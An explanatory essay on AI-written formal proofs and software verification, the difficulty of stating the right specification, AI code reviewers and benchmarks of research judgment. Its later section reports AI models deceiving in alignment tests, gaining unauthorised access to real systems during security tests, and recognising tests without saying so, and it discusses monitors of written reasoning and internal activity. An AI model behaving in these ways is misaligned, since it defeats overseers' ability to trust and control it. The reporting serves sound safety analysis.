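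In 2026, AI made long proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic reports that Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using the proof checker Lean. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. At 400 lines an hour, reading it would take a person about 16 years of full-time work. Because Lean checks the proof, a mathematician can instead read the statement of the theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who saw the proof, said that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

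Even a short statement needs care. Leaving out the word "positive" would make the theorem false, since $0^n + 1^n = 1^n$. Lean would then never accept a proof, so the mistake would come to light. A more dangerous mistake is to write down something true that isn't what anyone meant. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example based on a theorem that, under certain conditions, a function reaches a highest value. Here are the correct version and a faulty one:

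$$\exists x\;\forall y:\; f(y) \le f(x) \qquad\qquad \forall y\;\exists x:\; f(y) \le f(x)$$

The version on the left means that some point $x$ has a value at least as high as that of every other point. The version on the right means only that for each point $y$, some point has a value at least as high, which is always true because $y$ itself qualifies. Lean accepts both as properly written statements, and the second is easy to prove, but its proof doesn't show that a highest value exists.

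This year's proofs about fluid flow also show why a theorem's exact statement matters. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes OpenAI's computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge proved that this can happen without an outside force, as Terence Tao explains in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). A proof checker can confirm both results, but experts have to judge what each one means for the original question.

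#### From theorems to software

Similar methods already work on real programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Software turned these tests into formal statements, and Claude proved that no input of up to 64 MB could cause such a failure. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. While working on them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

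This is a large advance on earlier work. Tolmach and Klaus note that experts spent years specifying seL4, the core of an operating system, before proving that its 8,700 lines of code were correct. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate proofs, companies could prove that whole classes of security flaws are absent instead of racing to patch them. Galois specialises in such methods, so it would benefit from their adoption. People may soon have little reason to read code for flaws that can be ruled out this way.

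But almost every program needs to avoid memory errors, so engineers don't have to decide afresh what to prove, as they do for most of what a particular business wants. Suppose an engineer at the online shop asks for a proof that no order gets more than one refund. The faulty three-line program with the missing `await` meets this requirement because it never refunds anybody. Requiring exactly one refund per cancelled order would expose the fault, but it still wouldn't specify how much the shop should pay back.

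AI can also write these requirements, but less reliably than it can prove them. *FaithformBench* (Cornish et al., 2026) tested eight AI systems on translating steps of mathematical reasoning, some with deliberate errors, into formal statements. Tolmach and Klaus describe one of the faulty steps: if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The correct value is 45. One system's translation made $x$ a whole number. No whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Among the four systems trained specially for translation, those that translated correct reasoning better were also more likely to hide errors like this.

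Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's formal statements passed Lean's checks but only 60.5% kept their intended meaning. Using AI to check the statements helps only partly, since AI judges in another study they cite missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications.

A proof can also describe the wrong program or leave out software the program depends on. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement, it produced something close to a published description of the general method. This passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports a memory error found by testing a proven file-compression program. The error was in the underlying software that runs Lean programs, which the proof didn't cover.

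Tolmach and Klaus conclude that the hard part of verification is now deciding what to prove and describing the program accurately. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells help with this work, but most of their examples come from other people's research. Writing precise requirements can itself reveal mistakes. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, found several bugs this way that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

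### Judgement without an answer key

AI reviewers can also look for faults that no test or proof covers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs, like the missing refund, that break an unwritten rule about how a program should behave. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. People fixed only 39% of the hidden faults in one of the experiments described earlier, so AI reviewers don't have to be perfect to be worth using instead.

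Judgements that have no agreed right answer, such as whether a design will cause trouble in three years, are harder to automate. There is little direct evidence on how well AI judges software designs, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a similar skill by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed disagreements with a partner and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores from researchers who were confident in their judgement.

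The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree 77% of the time, or 83% on the 50 pairs where they could compare people directly.

Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right, so it must have got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. A code reviewer with this weakness might approve a change that does exactly what was requested, even if the request was a mistake.

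Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, but newer ones haven't yet. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) reports that in a November rerun, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. The rerun used too few pairs to show that models are getting worse.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence that where AI models' research ideas differ from researchers' own, the models' ideas are not better. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with what people in the same fields were working on. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals less likely to succeed than human papers from 2026, and gave the lowest ratings to those with ideas found in no human paper. But the experts may share their field's prejudices, and it isn't yet known which ideas will work.

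AI does much better when researchers can measure success. In August, Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten measurable kinds of misbehaviour in small models, using better methods than experienced researchers had proposed. It cautioned that the measurements are only proxies for the models' real-world behaviour. So automated checking will probably replace human checking soonest where a company can measure what it wants.

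### An able checker must also be trustworthy

An AI reviewer that can find every fault is no use if it doesn't report what it finds, so companies need evidence about how an AI behaves as well as what it can do. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

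In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to failures in Anthropic's own security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. An AI reviewer with the same tendencies might find reasons to approve a change because its task was to get the change finished.

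OpenAI's tests did catch the problem before release, which is encouraging. But passing such a test is weaker evidence of reliability than failing one is of a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes an earlier model, cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

Companies can use a second AI to check the first, though copies of the same model are likely to miss the same errors. They can also monitor a model while it works, most simply by reading its output and written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that this may catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic is therefore developing monitors that examine a model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente,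 Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one approach, which translates that activity into ordinary text. It revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested without writing this down. Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, but in December Lindsey's team said they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

People reading code would not necessarily do better. An engineer who misses ordinary faults would probably also miss a well-hidden one, particularly in a program too long to read. Distrust of AI is a reason to keep some independent check, such as a person, a proof, or a restriction on what an agent can do.

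### How long will the skill matter?

Some people think human coding skill will soon hardly matter. An Anthropic employee advised aspiring engineers to get good at having AI write code and to concentrate on higher-level concepts. A company could test this view by planting serious faults in its programs and comparing what AI reviewers catch alone with what they catch alongside skilled engineers. If the engineers found almost nothing that the AI had missed, even when the faults were subtle or the requests unclear, their skill would no longer add much.

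If human skill matters only for a transition period, engineers should contribute less each year. In October, about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A rapid fall in that figure would suggest that the need is temporary, as would rising scores on tests like TASTE. Companies would then have good reason to keep today's engineers in practice, but less reason to train large numbers of people who would become senior in the late 2030s. However, a company that expects the transition to last five years may have few people left who can check the work if it lasts fifteen.

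The case for keeping skilled people permanently is strongest for the most dangerous software, because it is hard to show that very rare failures won't happen. If a system has completed $n$ independent trials without a serious failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about:

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that fewer than one job in 100,000 goes badly wrong would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, assuming the trials resemble real use and the AI behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. The case for human checking would be stronger if skilled engineers kept finding dangerous faults in code that AI reviewers had approved, and weaker if proofs came to cover most of the ways the software can fail and monitors became dependable.

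People could also remain necessary without needing to know how to program. Someone still has to decide what a program should do and notice when an agent has chosen badly, but it isn't clear that this takes coding skill. To test this, researchers could ask experienced programmers and people who know the business but can't code to write requirements for the same program, then count the serious mistakes that each group's requirements fail to prevent. If the programmers' requirements were no better, companies could keep people in charge of AI without worrying much about whether they can still debug.
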